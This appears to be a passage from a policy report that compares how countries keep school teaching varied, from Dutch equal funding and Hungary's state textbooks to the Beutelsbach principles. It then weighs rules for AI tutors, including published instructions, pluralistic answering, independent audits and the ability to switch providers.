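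Somebody also has to notice the mistake. Companies can keep text from before AI systems became common and train new models on it. But *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that such text can't restore the independence of people whose behaviour AI has already shaped. The engineers who check a new model may have learned the same mistake at school from an earlier model.

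## School systems that kept several sources of teaching

A mistaken lesson is easier to correct if some schools never taught it. Several European countries have tried to keep teaching varied by paying for different kinds of school, letting teachers choose their own books, or requiring each teacher to present more than one view. An arrangement like this has worked if four things are true:

- Pupils around the country went on hearing different views.
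- The arrangement survived governments that disliked some of those views.
- Pupils learned as much as they would have otherwise.
- Society didn't split into groups with little contact or trust.

Diversity and cohesion can conflict, because pupils from very different schools have less in common.

### The Dutch settlement of 1917

In the nineteenth century, Dutch liberals wanted neutral public schools, while Protestants and Catholics wanted public money for their own. Ouders & Onderwijs' *The Dutch school system* describes the bargain that ended the dispute in 1917. Liberals and socialists needed the religious parties' support to change the constitution so that every man could vote. The religious parties agreed, and in return their schools got as much government money as public ones.

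Article 23 of the Dutch constitution still lets any group of citizens found a school at public expense if the school attracts enough pupils. *Parental Choice in the Netherlands* (Ladd, Fiske and Ruijs, 2009) reports that private schools follow the same general curriculum guidelines and pay scales as public ones, but may turn away families who do not accept their values. The state funds schools per pupil, and from the mid-1980s to 2006 a child of poorly educated immigrants counted as 1.9 pupils. Schools with many disadvantaged children could therefore employ 57% more teachers per pupil than schools with few or none.

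National inspectors examine every school's teaching and test results and publish what they find. Only the minister can close a school, by withdrawing its funding. The inspectors also check citizenship teaching. Letschert and Tielen (2026) told parliament in *Antwoord op schriftelijke vragen van de vaste commissie voor Onderwijs* that 53% of 506 sampled primary schools and 65% of 348 secondary schools had been ordered to improve their citizenship teaching. Most often, the lessons lacked clear aims and coherence or didn't suit the school's pupils.

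According to CBS's *Onderwijsinstellingen; grootte, soort, levensbeschouwelijke grondslag*, about 33% of pupils in ordinary Dutch primary schools attended Catholic schools in 2021/22, 30% public schools, 28% Protestant schools and 10% other private schools. These shares had hardly changed since 2003/04. But the schools vary less than these labels suggest. Church attendance has fallen sharply, and by 2005 more than a quarter of Protestant pupils attended a school of another religion or none. Islamic, Hindu, orthodox Protestant and Montessori schools probably add more variety than the old division between Catholic and Protestant schools.

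The Dutch freedom to found schools has survived some political hostility. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several politicians wanted to limit Islamic schools, although inspectors found no evidence that the schools were undermining Dutch law or basic values. In May 2025, the largest party in the governing coalition was Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom, which had campaigned for a country without Islamic schools. That month, *Record 9 Islamic primary schools opening in Netherlands next year* (NL Times, 2025) reported that the education ministry had approved nine new Islamic primary schools.

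Wilders's party didn't run the education ministry, and it had shelved its demand in order to join the coalition. The law also gave ministers little choice. The education ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) explains that the government can limit new schools only through uniform national criteria, such as proof that enough parents are interested, and can't judge whether a school is desirable. Changing that would mean amending the constitution, which requires a two-thirds majority after an election. No Dutch government with such a majority has tried to end the arrangement, so it is unclear whether it would survive a determined attempt.

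Evidence on attainment is hard to interpret. Ladd and colleagues wrote in 2009 that Dutch pupils outperformed those of many other developed countries. By 2025 almost 40% of Dutch 15-year-olds were below the basic level in reading, according to Dagblad010's *Leesvaardigheid Nederlandse scholieren opnieuw hard gedaald* (2026), though Dutch maths scores remained above the average of 14 western and southern European countries. OECD (2026) reports that reading scores also fell across the OECD, by 28 points between 2015 and 2025. The Netherlands funded independent schools equally throughout, so equal funding probably explains neither the earlier strong results nor the later decline.

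Comparing schools within the country is a little more informative. Letschert and Tielen's figures come from a sample of primary schools that inspectors visited between 2023 and 2025. The inspectors judged 17% of public schools inadequate or very weak, against 16% of Protestant, 10% of Catholic and 18% of other private schools. The sample included only 130 Catholic schools, so their lower rate could be due to chance. The figures give no sign that private control lowers quality, but they can't show what would have happened if every school had been public.

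Variety requires money and staff. About 500 of roughly 6,000 primary schools stay open only because of exceptions to minimum-size rules, while other schools can't find enough teachers. The government wants to tighten those exceptions, but it may still fund the last school of a particular religion or philosophy in an area.

The most serious criticism of these systems is that they segregate pupils. If a city had two schools of 100 pupils each, one with 80 disadvantaged immigrant pupils and the other with 20, the average disadvantaged immigrant pupil would attend a school where 68% of pupils were disadvantaged immigrants (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%). To give both schools the same mix by moving only disadvantaged immigrant pupils, the city would have to move 60 of its 100. One school would then have 20 pupils from each group, and the other would have 80 from each.

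Ladd and colleagues found that the four largest Dutch cities had similar figures between 1997 and 2005, at about 70% and just over 60%. In the 100 largest school districts of the American South and border states, the average Black pupil attended a school that was 46% Black, and the figure for moves between white and non-white pupils was 43%.

Religious schools in the Netherlands had long taught rich and poor children together. Segregation became conspicuous after many low-skilled immigrants arrived and parents began to choose schools by reputation and by who else attended. *Choosing segregation or integration* attributes this segregation to both housing patterns and parents' choices. Schools in Dutch cities separated children by ethnic origin and parents' education, though the country didn't split between Catholics and Protestants. New primary schools have barely affected segregation since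 2023, according to the ministry's letter.

### Ending textbook approval in the Nordic countries

The Nordic countries kept most pupils in similar public schools but ended official approval of textbooks. Sweden ended its last official checks, on social studies books, in 1991. Finland ended textbook approval in 1992 and Norway in 2000.

Teachers could then use any book, combine several or write their own material. A ministry could no longer keep a chapter it disliked out of schools by refusing to approve the book. But teachers had to judge for themselves whether a book was accurate. Researchers could help with some of this, and Cambridge Assessment's *Changing texts* reports that Nordic textbook research expanded significantly in the 1980s and 1990s.

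After Finland ended schoolbook approval, publishers kept writing for the national curriculum because teachers still had to cover it. Two companies, Otava and Sanoma Pro, came to sell most of the country's schoolbooks. The change therefore removed one point of control over schoolbooks but did not produce many independent sources.

Finnish pupils had the best reading results in the first PISA round, in 2000, but their scores have fallen a long way since. Finland had no textbook approval in either period. The reform left pupils in the same classrooms, so it had little potential to divide society. It is also largely untested against hostile governments, because none of the three countries has since had a government that tried to impose a doctrine through schoolbooks. Any of them could restore approval with an ordinary law.

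### Hungary's return to state textbooks

From 2011, Hungary instead brought locally run schools under central management and gave the state a monopoly on distributing schoolbooks. Under a law that took effect in September 2014, a state body would also publish the books, and schools would choose from only two per subject and class. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán argued that publishers had been profiting by over-supplying schools, according to The Bookseller's *Hungary nationalises textbook market*. The head of parliament's education committee, a member of Orbán's own party, voted against the law.

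The government could displace competing books without banning them all at once. In the International Publishers Association's *Dr Ildikó Török of Mozaik Education*, a Hungarian publisher says that nearly all private publishers' licences for general subjects expired within five years. By then, almost every book schools ordered came from the state, except textbooks for learning foreign languages.

The official list could still look varied. Kurier.plus reported that a later catalogue had 2,907 titles from 52 publishers, and that the state education authority had published 54% of the titles. Each title counts once whether every school uses it or nobody orders it, so a list is a poor measure of what pupils read. Families did benefit, because the share of pupils entitled to free textbooks rose from 54% in 2013 to 85% in 2019.

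The courts were too slow to save the market. In December 2013 the director of the Hungarian publishers' association predicted that publishers would go bankrupt before they could win a case in Strasbourg (International Publishers Association, *Hungary nationalizes schoolbook market spelling ruin for educational publishers*). Almost five years later, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the monopoly had violated the property rights of companies that had distributed schoolbooks (*Konyv-Tar Kft and Others v. Hungary*, 2018). The case didn't concern pupils' access to more than one account of history.

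A constitutional guarantee like the Dutch one might not have stopped Orbán either. His party and its ally had the two-thirds majority needed to rewrite the constitution, and had already done so in 2011.

### Several views from one teacher

A country can also require each teacher to present several views, much as Germany's broadcasting councils look for balance within a single broadcaster. In the early 1970s, West Germany's left and right fought bitterly over what politics lessons were for. In 1976, educators from both sides met in Beutelsbach, a small town near Stuttgart. They didn't sign or vote on anything. One participant, Wehling (1977), in *Konsens à la Beutelsbach*, wrote up three principles on which they seemed to agree:

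1. Teachers may not overwhelm pupils with the opinions they want them to hold, and so prevent them from forming their own.
2. Teachers must present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics.
3. Pupils must learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests, and to look for ways of influencing the situation in line with those interests.

In a lesson on whether to cap rents, for example, the teacher would present both tenants' and landlords' arguments and wouldn't mark a pupil down for favouring either side. Pupils would also work out how a cap would affect their own families and whom they could lobby about it. Critics thought this emphasis on skills let educators avoid correcting their own content. Wehling answered that he was looking for a minimal consensus, not a maximal one.

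The principles became widely accepted in German schools without becoming national law. This makes them hard for a parliament to repeal, but their force depends on teachers and education officials. Although the principles are meant to protect pupils from teachers, they can also be used to intimidate teachers. In 2018, for example, the Hamburg branch of the far-right party AfD opened a website where people could report teachers for lacking neutrality.

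England made the balanced treatment of political issues a legal duty for schools. Members of the House of Lords led by Baroness Cox added the requirement to an education bill in May 1986, and the government accepted the change in June, according to Julian Lewis's website. The current law, from 1996, requires schools to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views". Under the *Duty to secure balanced treatment of political issues*, they must also take reasonable steps to offer pupils "a balanced presentation of opposing views".

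Neither country can easily measure what its rule achieved, because it introduced the rule everywhere at about the same time. The rules can also make teachers cautious, as the Fairness Doctrine did with American broadcasters. In the UK Parliament's *Political Impartiality in Schools* (2022), a minister says the government had published new guidance because recent issues had left some teachers less confident about applying the law.

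### Who decides what is controversial

An English judge interpreted the duty of balance in 2007. According to the New Law Journal, the government had sent secondary schools Al Gore's climate film, *An Inconvenient Truth*, in a pack with four other short films and a reference to online guidance. A school governor sued, arguing that the film was partisan. In his judgment, which the National Archives publishes, the judge accepted that the film was broadly accurate about the causes and likely effects of climate change but identified nine errors or exaggerations. He let schools show the film if they gave teachers guidance on these points. He also held that "balanced" means fair and dispassionate, so a teacher needn't give every view equal time.

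The judge's decision separated the science of climate change from what governments should do about it. The Beutelsbach principles draw this line less clearly, because they mention both scholarship and politics. Hardly any climate scientist doubts that people are warming the planet, but some political parties do. If disagreement between parties is enough to make a question controversial, a party can make any fact controversial by denying it. Scholars could decide instead, but they can only settle factual questions such as how much the planet has warmed, not whether a poor family should pay more for petrol.

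Governments also have an interest in what counts as partisan. English ministers write the guidance on impartiality while taking one side in most of the disputes it covers. According to Slough Borough Council's summary, "partisan" views can include those of some campaign groups as well as many party policies, though teachers may explore all of these with pupils. An official who dislikes a campaign could use the label to discourage lessons on it.

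People disagree about whether schools should treat politics differently from religion. In *Religion and politics*, Lichten (2018) writes for the National Secular Society, which campaigns against faith schools. He points out that England allows schools to promote a religion, but a political party couldn't run a school to promote its views even if it paid the full cost.

Both rules also rely on disagreement that exists outside the classroom. If no party, scholar or newspaper defends a view, even a perfectly fair teacher probably won't mention it. If a society loses the variety of views that balanced classrooms pass on, those classrooms can't easily restore it.

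### One history textbook for France and Germany

France and Germany tried to write one history for pupils in both countries. School students proposed it in January 2003 at a youth parliament in Berlin, where they met President Jacques Chirac and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder. Ten historians, five from each country, worked on the first volume, according to EuroClio's *Histoire/Geschichte (2006)* (2018). It covered the period since 1945. Two volumes on earlier periods followed in 2008 and 2011, each with the same content in French and German.

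French and German authors wrote the textbook in pairs, so neither side could publish an account that the other rejected. Where French and German views of events differed, the book could present both for pupils to compare. The authors reportedly argued more about America's role after 1945 than about the wars between France and Germany.

Joint authorship didn't always balance the French and German traditions. Lange-Toennies (2012) found that the third volume's portrait of Napoleon was closer to that of French textbooks. Körber (2009), in *The Franco-German history textbook from the perspective of specialist didactics*, complained that political history dominated and newer topics were mostly missing. Authors who have to agree may fall back on subjects that both countries already teach.

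The joint German-French history textbook was the only textbook that all 16 German states had approved, according to Deutsche Welle's *Joint German-French History Book a History-Maker Itself*. But teachers showed little enthusiasm for it, as Lange-Toennies's article notes. French teachers had to prepare pupils for a national exam and German teachers for a state one, and the book didn't fit either curriculum exactly. France also changed its high school history curriculum from 2010, before the last volume came out. The book was used mainly in bilingual classes.

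Germany and Poland later produced a joint textbook, *Europe – Our History*, that follows national curricula. The Georg Eckert Institute reports that the co-chairs of the book's commission call it a success, partly because other publishers have begun to include more Polish history. They are judging their own project, but the effect is plausible, since even a book that few schools buy can change what pupils learn if other publishers copy it.

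### What each arrangement protects against

| Arrangement | Main protection | Main cost | How a government could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal funding for independent schools | Against a ministry that wants every school to teach its views | More small schools, and often more segregation | Amend the constitution |
| No textbook approval | Against officials who want passages removed | Nobody has to check a book before pupils use it | Restore approval, or supply free official books |
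| Beutelsbach principles | Against teachers who push one view | Arguments over what is controversial | Discipline or replace teachers who apply them |
| England's ban on partisan teaching | Against schools and teachers who promote a party's views | Teachers may avoid political subjects | Change the law or the guidance |
| Joint textbook | Against a one-sided national history | Slow negotiation and a poor fit with each curriculum | Stop approving or buying it |

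Rules about balance do little against a hostile ministry, which can tell teachers what counts as balanced. Equal funding does more, because a ministry would have to overcome thousands of schools with their own boards, teachers and parents. But a Dutch pupil in a strict religious school may still hear only one view, and balanced teaching would help that pupil more than equal funding does. A country can use both, and the Netherlands comes close by requiring its independent schools to teach citizenship.

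Independent schools may teach much the same material if they all prepare pupils for the same exam. China's imperial examinations had that effect on thousands of separate teachers. Dutch schools can choose their religion and teaching methods, but most pupils still finish secondary school with national exams.

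## Rules and arrangements for AI tutors

Dutch schools answer to many separate boards, but a ministry can choose an AI tutor for every school in one contract. How much power this gives the ministry or the provider depends on who picks the tutor, what instructions they give it, how it answers contested questions, who inspects it and how easily a school can stop using it.

### Who picks the tutor

Estonia's government launched AI Leap in February 2025. *Education Futures in the Making* (Bardone and Forsler, 2026) describes it as a partnership between the state and industry. The first plan was to give all teachers and pupils in grades 10 and 11 access to ChatGPT. A month later the organisers were negotiating with both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025). They ended up with OpenAI and Google. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement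 for schools* reports that the state pays about half the cost and private donors pay the rest.

*Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), published in Estonia's newspaper for teachers, Õpetajate Leht, cites a survey from early 2024, before Estonia's AI Leap programme began, in which 90% of upper secondary pupils had already used AI for learning. Ten months later, 47% of teachers had never used it in their work. AI Leap trained teachers first. In late 2025 it worked with about 900 pupils to test a learning app that asks questions instead of giving answers. All pupils in the programme got access at the end of January 2026.

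By March, 7,700 pupils had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week, according to Apolitical. These weekly users were fewer than one in five of the roughly 20,000 pupils the programme was meant to serve. OpenAI (2026) gave a figure of over 20,000 in May, which probably counts everyone with access.

Teachers liked the programme more than pupils did. In *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, Park (2026) checked an OpenAI report on its school partnerships against AI Leap's own first-year figures. Of 828 teachers who answered a survey, 794 used AI at work, and the 723 who estimated the time it saved them reported an average of 1.8 hours a week. But 182 users of the pupils' app rated it 3.07 out of 5, and the share unlikely to recommend it exceeded the share of enthusiasts by 27.5 percentage points. Schools also differed greatly. In Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), a participant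 in AI Leap's student programme interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five schools and found that people at some schools couldn't create an account.

OpenAI, AI Leap, the University of Tartu and Stanford University are studying how the tools affect learning among more than 20,000 Estonian pupils, and OpenAI has promised to publish the findings. Park found no results on learning in the November 2026 report. The partners describe the project as a study of learning, so even excellent results might not show whether the tutor had changed what pupils believe about, for example, Estonia's decades under Soviet rule. Adding a few survey questions would be an easy way to find out.

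AI Leap expanded to vocational schools in autumn 2026, and its director told Õpetajate Leht, in *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), that he knew of no vocational school that didn't want to join. The programme aims to reach 48,000 pupils and 6,700 teachers within two years (Euronews, 2026). It spreads the power to shape beliefs more widely than El Salvador's agreement with xAI does because it uses two providers, although a single foundation negotiates with both.

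In March 2025 South Korea introduced AI textbooks for English, mathematics and computing, written by about a dozen publishers and approved by the state. The government had planned to spend $760 million on teacher training over three years, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). It had put off social studies until 2027, so the first textbooks covered few contested questions.

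In December 2024, before the project began, the opposition-controlled parliament voted to reclassify the AI textbooks as "educational materials", which schools need not adopt, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Downgrades AI Textbooks to 'Educational Materials'*. The acting president vetoed the bill, but the education ministry let schools decide whether to use the textbooks in the first year. Adoption stayed in the 30% range in the first half of 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Digital Textbook Prevention Act' Proposed* reported.

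After the opposition won the presidency in June, parliament passed a similar bill on 4 August. It limited textbooks to printed books and e-books, which removed the legal and financial basis for AI textbooks (The Star, *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, 2025). Publishers that had spent years on development were unlikely to recover their money. Yoo (2025), in *Why halting South Korea's AI textbook project matters*, reports that supporters of the change saw it as a pause to a hasty launch, while critics thought it wasted the investment. As with the state history textbook of 2017, a change of government ended the project before anyone had good evidence of how it affected pupils.

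South Korea's original plan had several publishers, all subject to one approval process. The new law gives schools more say, but many probably won't buy a product they have to pay for themselves. So the law weakens the state's control over AI lessons and may leave fewer companies making them.

In June 2026 the government selected six British companies to help develop its AI tutoring tools for England, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026). It had not yet decided what schools would use. If schools can eventually choose among six products, the programme will spread power among companies and head teachers. It will spread that power less widely if the products run on one or two underlying models, so the government should ask each company which model it uses.

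A ministry could also let teachers choose, as the Nordic countries do with textbooks, and pay for any tutor that meets basic safety rules. This would make it harder for a government to push one account of history through a single contract. The main drawback is that teachers may all choose the same tutor. In AI Leap's spring survey, most teachers used ChatGPT and only a third also used Gemini. Teachers can't read through a tutor before choosing it, as they can a book, so they will tend to pick a name they know.

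### What the tutor is told

From January to June 2026, a team led by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics assessed the risks of Estonia's programme. AI Leap commissioned the assessment and published a summary. The team identified 12 risks, including "value drift", meaning that an app controlled by an outside company might convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. The team also warned that the app might not be grounded well enough in Estonia's curriculum and culture.

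China regulates the answers that AI services give. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion must go through a security assessment and register with the authorities.

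A Chinese technical standard turns these duties into tests. A company must keep a list of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company must also keep a list of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. American broadcasters could satisfy the Fairness Doctrine by avoiding difficult subjects, but a Chinese AI tutor that refuses questions about the political system fails the test. Hundreds of registered services compete, but the rules still concentrate epistemic power because one government decides what all of them may say.

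The US federal government has tried to influence AI companies through its purchasing. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Their developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to get basic documents from suppliers, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses.

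These purchasing rules don't apply to ordinary public schools, which states and districts run, and another federal law bars federal officials from controlling the curriculum. The rules could still affect what pupils hear because, as with textbooks, a very large buyer may get a provider to change the one model it sells to everyone. The order also gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, so the government is taking a side while defining neutrality. The disclosure rules spread power a little, because buyers learn more about the model, but letting the government define neutrality concentrates power, whichever party holds the presidency.

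The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates decisions about pupils more than what they learn. It treats an AI system as high-risk if schools use it to admit pupils, mark their work, decide what level they should study at or detect cheating in tests. This probably covers a tutor that assesses a pupil's answers and uses the results to steer her lessons, but not a general chatbot that explains the French Revolution. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep logs and let people oversee the system. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have backed a delay until December 2027.

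None of these duties requires a tutor to give a fair account of a war, and the EU's treaties leave the content of teaching to member states. The Act also obliges companies that train general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training data, which outsiders can use to look for sources that the models share. Outsiders therefore learn a little about the models, but the Act hardly changes who decides what a tutor teaches. The paperwork may favour large providers, which can more easily afford it.

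A simpler rule would make providers and ministries publish the operating instructions of every tutor used in public schools, with a dated record of changes. These texts are powerful but short enough for a parent to read in a minute. Bućan and colleagues used descriptions of only 70 to 250 words to move seven models across the political spectrum, and the models rarely refused to follow them. Publication would also have exposed several of the changes to Grok sooner.

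The main weakness of this rule is that a slant can come from training, in which case the published instructions would look harmless. Outsiders would also have to trust that the published text is the one in use. Publication therefore works much better against a ministry or company that makes a crude, hurried change to the instructions than against one that has time to retrain the model.

### How the tutor answers contested questions

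Instructions can tell a tutor to be fair, but there are several ways to be fair. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for an AI system to reflect people's different values and opinions:

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a society considers acceptable.
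- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from whatever viewpoint the user chooses.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as people in a particular population would give it.

Suppose pupils ask their tutor whether the voting age should be 16. In their country, 35% of adults say yes, 55% say no and 10% are undecided.

An Overton-pluralistic tutor would explain that 16-year-olds can work and pay tax, and will live with the results of elections longer than older voters. It would add that many people consider them too inexperienced or too dependent on their parents to vote, and that some countries compromise by letting them vote only in local elections. It could mention that Austria has let 16-year-olds vote in national elections since 2007, so pupils can look for evidence there. A steerable tutor would argue from a particular viewpoint if the teacher asked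 it to, such as that of a conservative who wants to keep the voting age at 18. A distributional tutor would give each pupil one opinion, chosen at random in proportion to the survey results.

| Approach | What one pupil hears | What 100 pupils hear between them |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | The main arguments on each side and a compromise | The same arguments 100 times |
| Steerable | The best case for one chosen view | Whatever views the teacher or pupils choose |
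| Distributional | One opinion | About 35 answers of yes, 55 of no and 10 undecided |

The distributional tutor serves individual pupils badly, because each one hears only one opinion, chosen at random. But it is the only one of the three that guarantees classmates will arrive with different answers, and that disagreement gives them the warning Condorcet wanted them to have. It would also reproduce the population's mistakes. If 20% of adults believed that a safe vaccine was dangerous, it would tell one pupil in five that the vaccine was dangerous. A better use of the idea is to tell every pupil how opinion is divided, and to answer questions of fact from the evidence.

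In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,200 Americans to rate how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their views. The researchers grouped people who held similar views and counted the groups that felt well represented. On average, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean that every group felt well represented. A tutor that seems balanced to its designers may therefore leave out views that many families hold. But a low score isn't always a fault, since some of those views may be mistaken.

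Models seem highly steerable in the study by Bućan and colleagues, but the study cites work by Chang and colleagues that found recent models less steerable than they appear, because asking for one change often causes others. A teacher who asks for a conservative's case on the voting age might also get a harsher tone, or opinions about immigration. Someone also has to choose the viewpoint. A teacher can have pupils hear both sides, but a pupil who always asks for her own side's arguments will learn only how to defend what she already thinks.

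Sorensen and colleagues tested the third approach by comparing models' answers to survey questions with people's answers. The further training that makes models helpful usually moved their answers away from the human distribution, often by making them give the same answer nearly every time. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister and colleagues, 2024) reports that models were better at describing how a group's opinions divide than at imitating the group answer by answer. This favours a tutor that describes the split in opinion over one that answers as members of the group would.

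The Overton approach is probably the best default for ordinary lessons, with steering as an exercise that a teacher sets. But as with Germany's Beutelsbach principles, somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. If one provider decides this for many countries, pupils could hear a full debate on every question and still never meet the views the provider left out.

### Who inspects the tutor

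England has published product safety standards for generative AI in schools, and updated them in January 2026. Products should filter harmful content, record what pupils do and alert staff to problems. The update added expectations about pupils' thinking and wellbeing. A tutor should normally give hints before full answers, avoid encouraging emotional dependence, and not use flattery or pressure to keep a pupil talking. These rules could reduce belief offloading, because a pupil who has to work towards an answer has more chance to judge it. But the standards have no heading for political balance, so schools' older legal duty has to cover it.

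Schools can seldom judge the products themselves. EdReports, an American non-profit that reviews teaching materials, looked at ten vendors that had added AI features, and only one offered third-party evidence that the features helped pupils learn. Apfel's *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration* also reports EdReports' warning that companies change the AI behind the scenes, which makes it hard for schools to know whether a product still works.

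According to Park, OpenAI advises governments to commission independent evaluations that the supplier can't veto, and warns that account numbers and satisfaction scores are not evidence of learning. A Greek ministerial decision of May 2026 makes participation voluntary for schools, requires trained teachers to supervise, and forbids fully automated marking decisions. These are sensible checks on how schools use a tutor, but they wouldn't reveal a slanted account of, for example, the Greek civil war.

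To check for slants, an independent auditor could put several hundred questions to every approved tutor each month, in several wordings and in each language that pupils use, and publish all the answers. Comparing the answers from month to month would reveal unannounced changes, and the archive would show what each tutor used to teach. This testing would cost far less than reading pupils' conversations and wouldn't invade their privacy.

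The auditor could become a new textbook board. It would have to choose the questions and decide which answers are slanted, and a pressure group or ministry could take control of it, as the United Daughters of the Confederacy did with North Carolina's textbook commission. This risk is much smaller if auditors can only publish their findings, not approve or ban a tutor. Governments could also fund two or three auditors with different politics and let universities and newspapers run their own tests on the same terms.

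### How easily a school can leave

Inspecting an AI tutor does little good if a school that dislikes the results has to keep using it. In September 2026 the American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest teachers' union, published contract terms that let schools end an agreement and seek damages if the supplier breaks the terms. Microsoft accepted them and Anthropic followed, Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*. About two dozen districts have expressed interest in adding the terms to their Microsoft contracts. The terms Keierleber describes include bans on training models with pupils' data and on chatbots designed to create emotional attachment. None of the terms described would let a district end its contract over a slanted history lesson, but a similar clause could.

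Large school districts can stop using AI tools. New York City announced a one-year halt in September to AI tools for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles restricted them for all ages. Opting out is harder when a company bundles AI with something else schools need. Google told districts they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features, and 39 Democrats in Washington asked regulators to investigate. A small district with no alternative to Google's software has much less bargaining power than Los Angeles.

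Governments could make it easier to leave a provider by requiring every school system to use at least two unrelated ones. "Unrelated" should mean that they have different owners and different underlying models, with neither model trained on the other's answers. If each provider already serves some schools, the ministry has staff who know how to use both, and it can move schools from one to the other if a provider raises its price or changes its model's answers. The Tartu team counted rising prices and service failures among Estonia's risks. Estonia is already close to meeting the two-provider requirement.

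A rule that pupils must have a choice of AI tutors from two providers would protect them from control by a single company much better than from shared mistakes, because rival models often leave out the same things. It also won't help if both providers follow the same ministry's instructions. The rule is still worth having, since being able to switch is valuable even when the two tutors agree.

A government could go further by limiting each provider's share of attention. Germany presumes that a television company with 30% of viewing has too much power over opinion, and a similar threshold could apply to AI tutors. The government would first have to decide whether to count all learning time or only AI tutoring. If pupils spend 10% of their learning time with AI tutors and one provider supplies 80% of that, the provider would exceed almost any limit on its share of AI tutoring but no plausible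 limit on its share of all learning time, which is only 8%. Counting only AI tutoring would give the government warning before AI becomes a large part of education, but it would treat a minor supplement as if it were already dominant.

Such a limit is hardest to justify when one tutor is clearly better than the others, because it would give some pupils a worse tutor to guard against misuse that may never happen. It also wouldn't cover most pupils' use at home, unless the government was willing to tell families which chatbot to use. A government could instead let a popular provider exceed the limit but impose extra requirements, such as published instructions, monthly audits and help for schools that want to switch.

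School systems can also avoid depending on a few companies by using publicly owned or open-weight models. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model whose weights, training data and methods are open. A school system that runs its own copy of such a model can keep it unchanged for as long as it likes, and no company can withdraw it or rewrite its instructions. Researchers can also examine how Apertus was trained, which they can't do with ChatGPT.

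But a ministry that owns the model controls the training, the instructions and the curriculum, which concentrates power in whoever runs the government. Many families liked Hungary's takeover of schoolbooks because the books were free, and a free public tutor could push out its rivals in the same way. An independent board like those of public broadcasters would help, as long as the governing party can't fill it with its own members. The Tartu team warned of another problem, that a system built with Estonia's own skills and infrastructure might be worse and less secure than a foreign cloud service. A country could limit both problems by paying for a public model as one option among several and letting schools refuse it.
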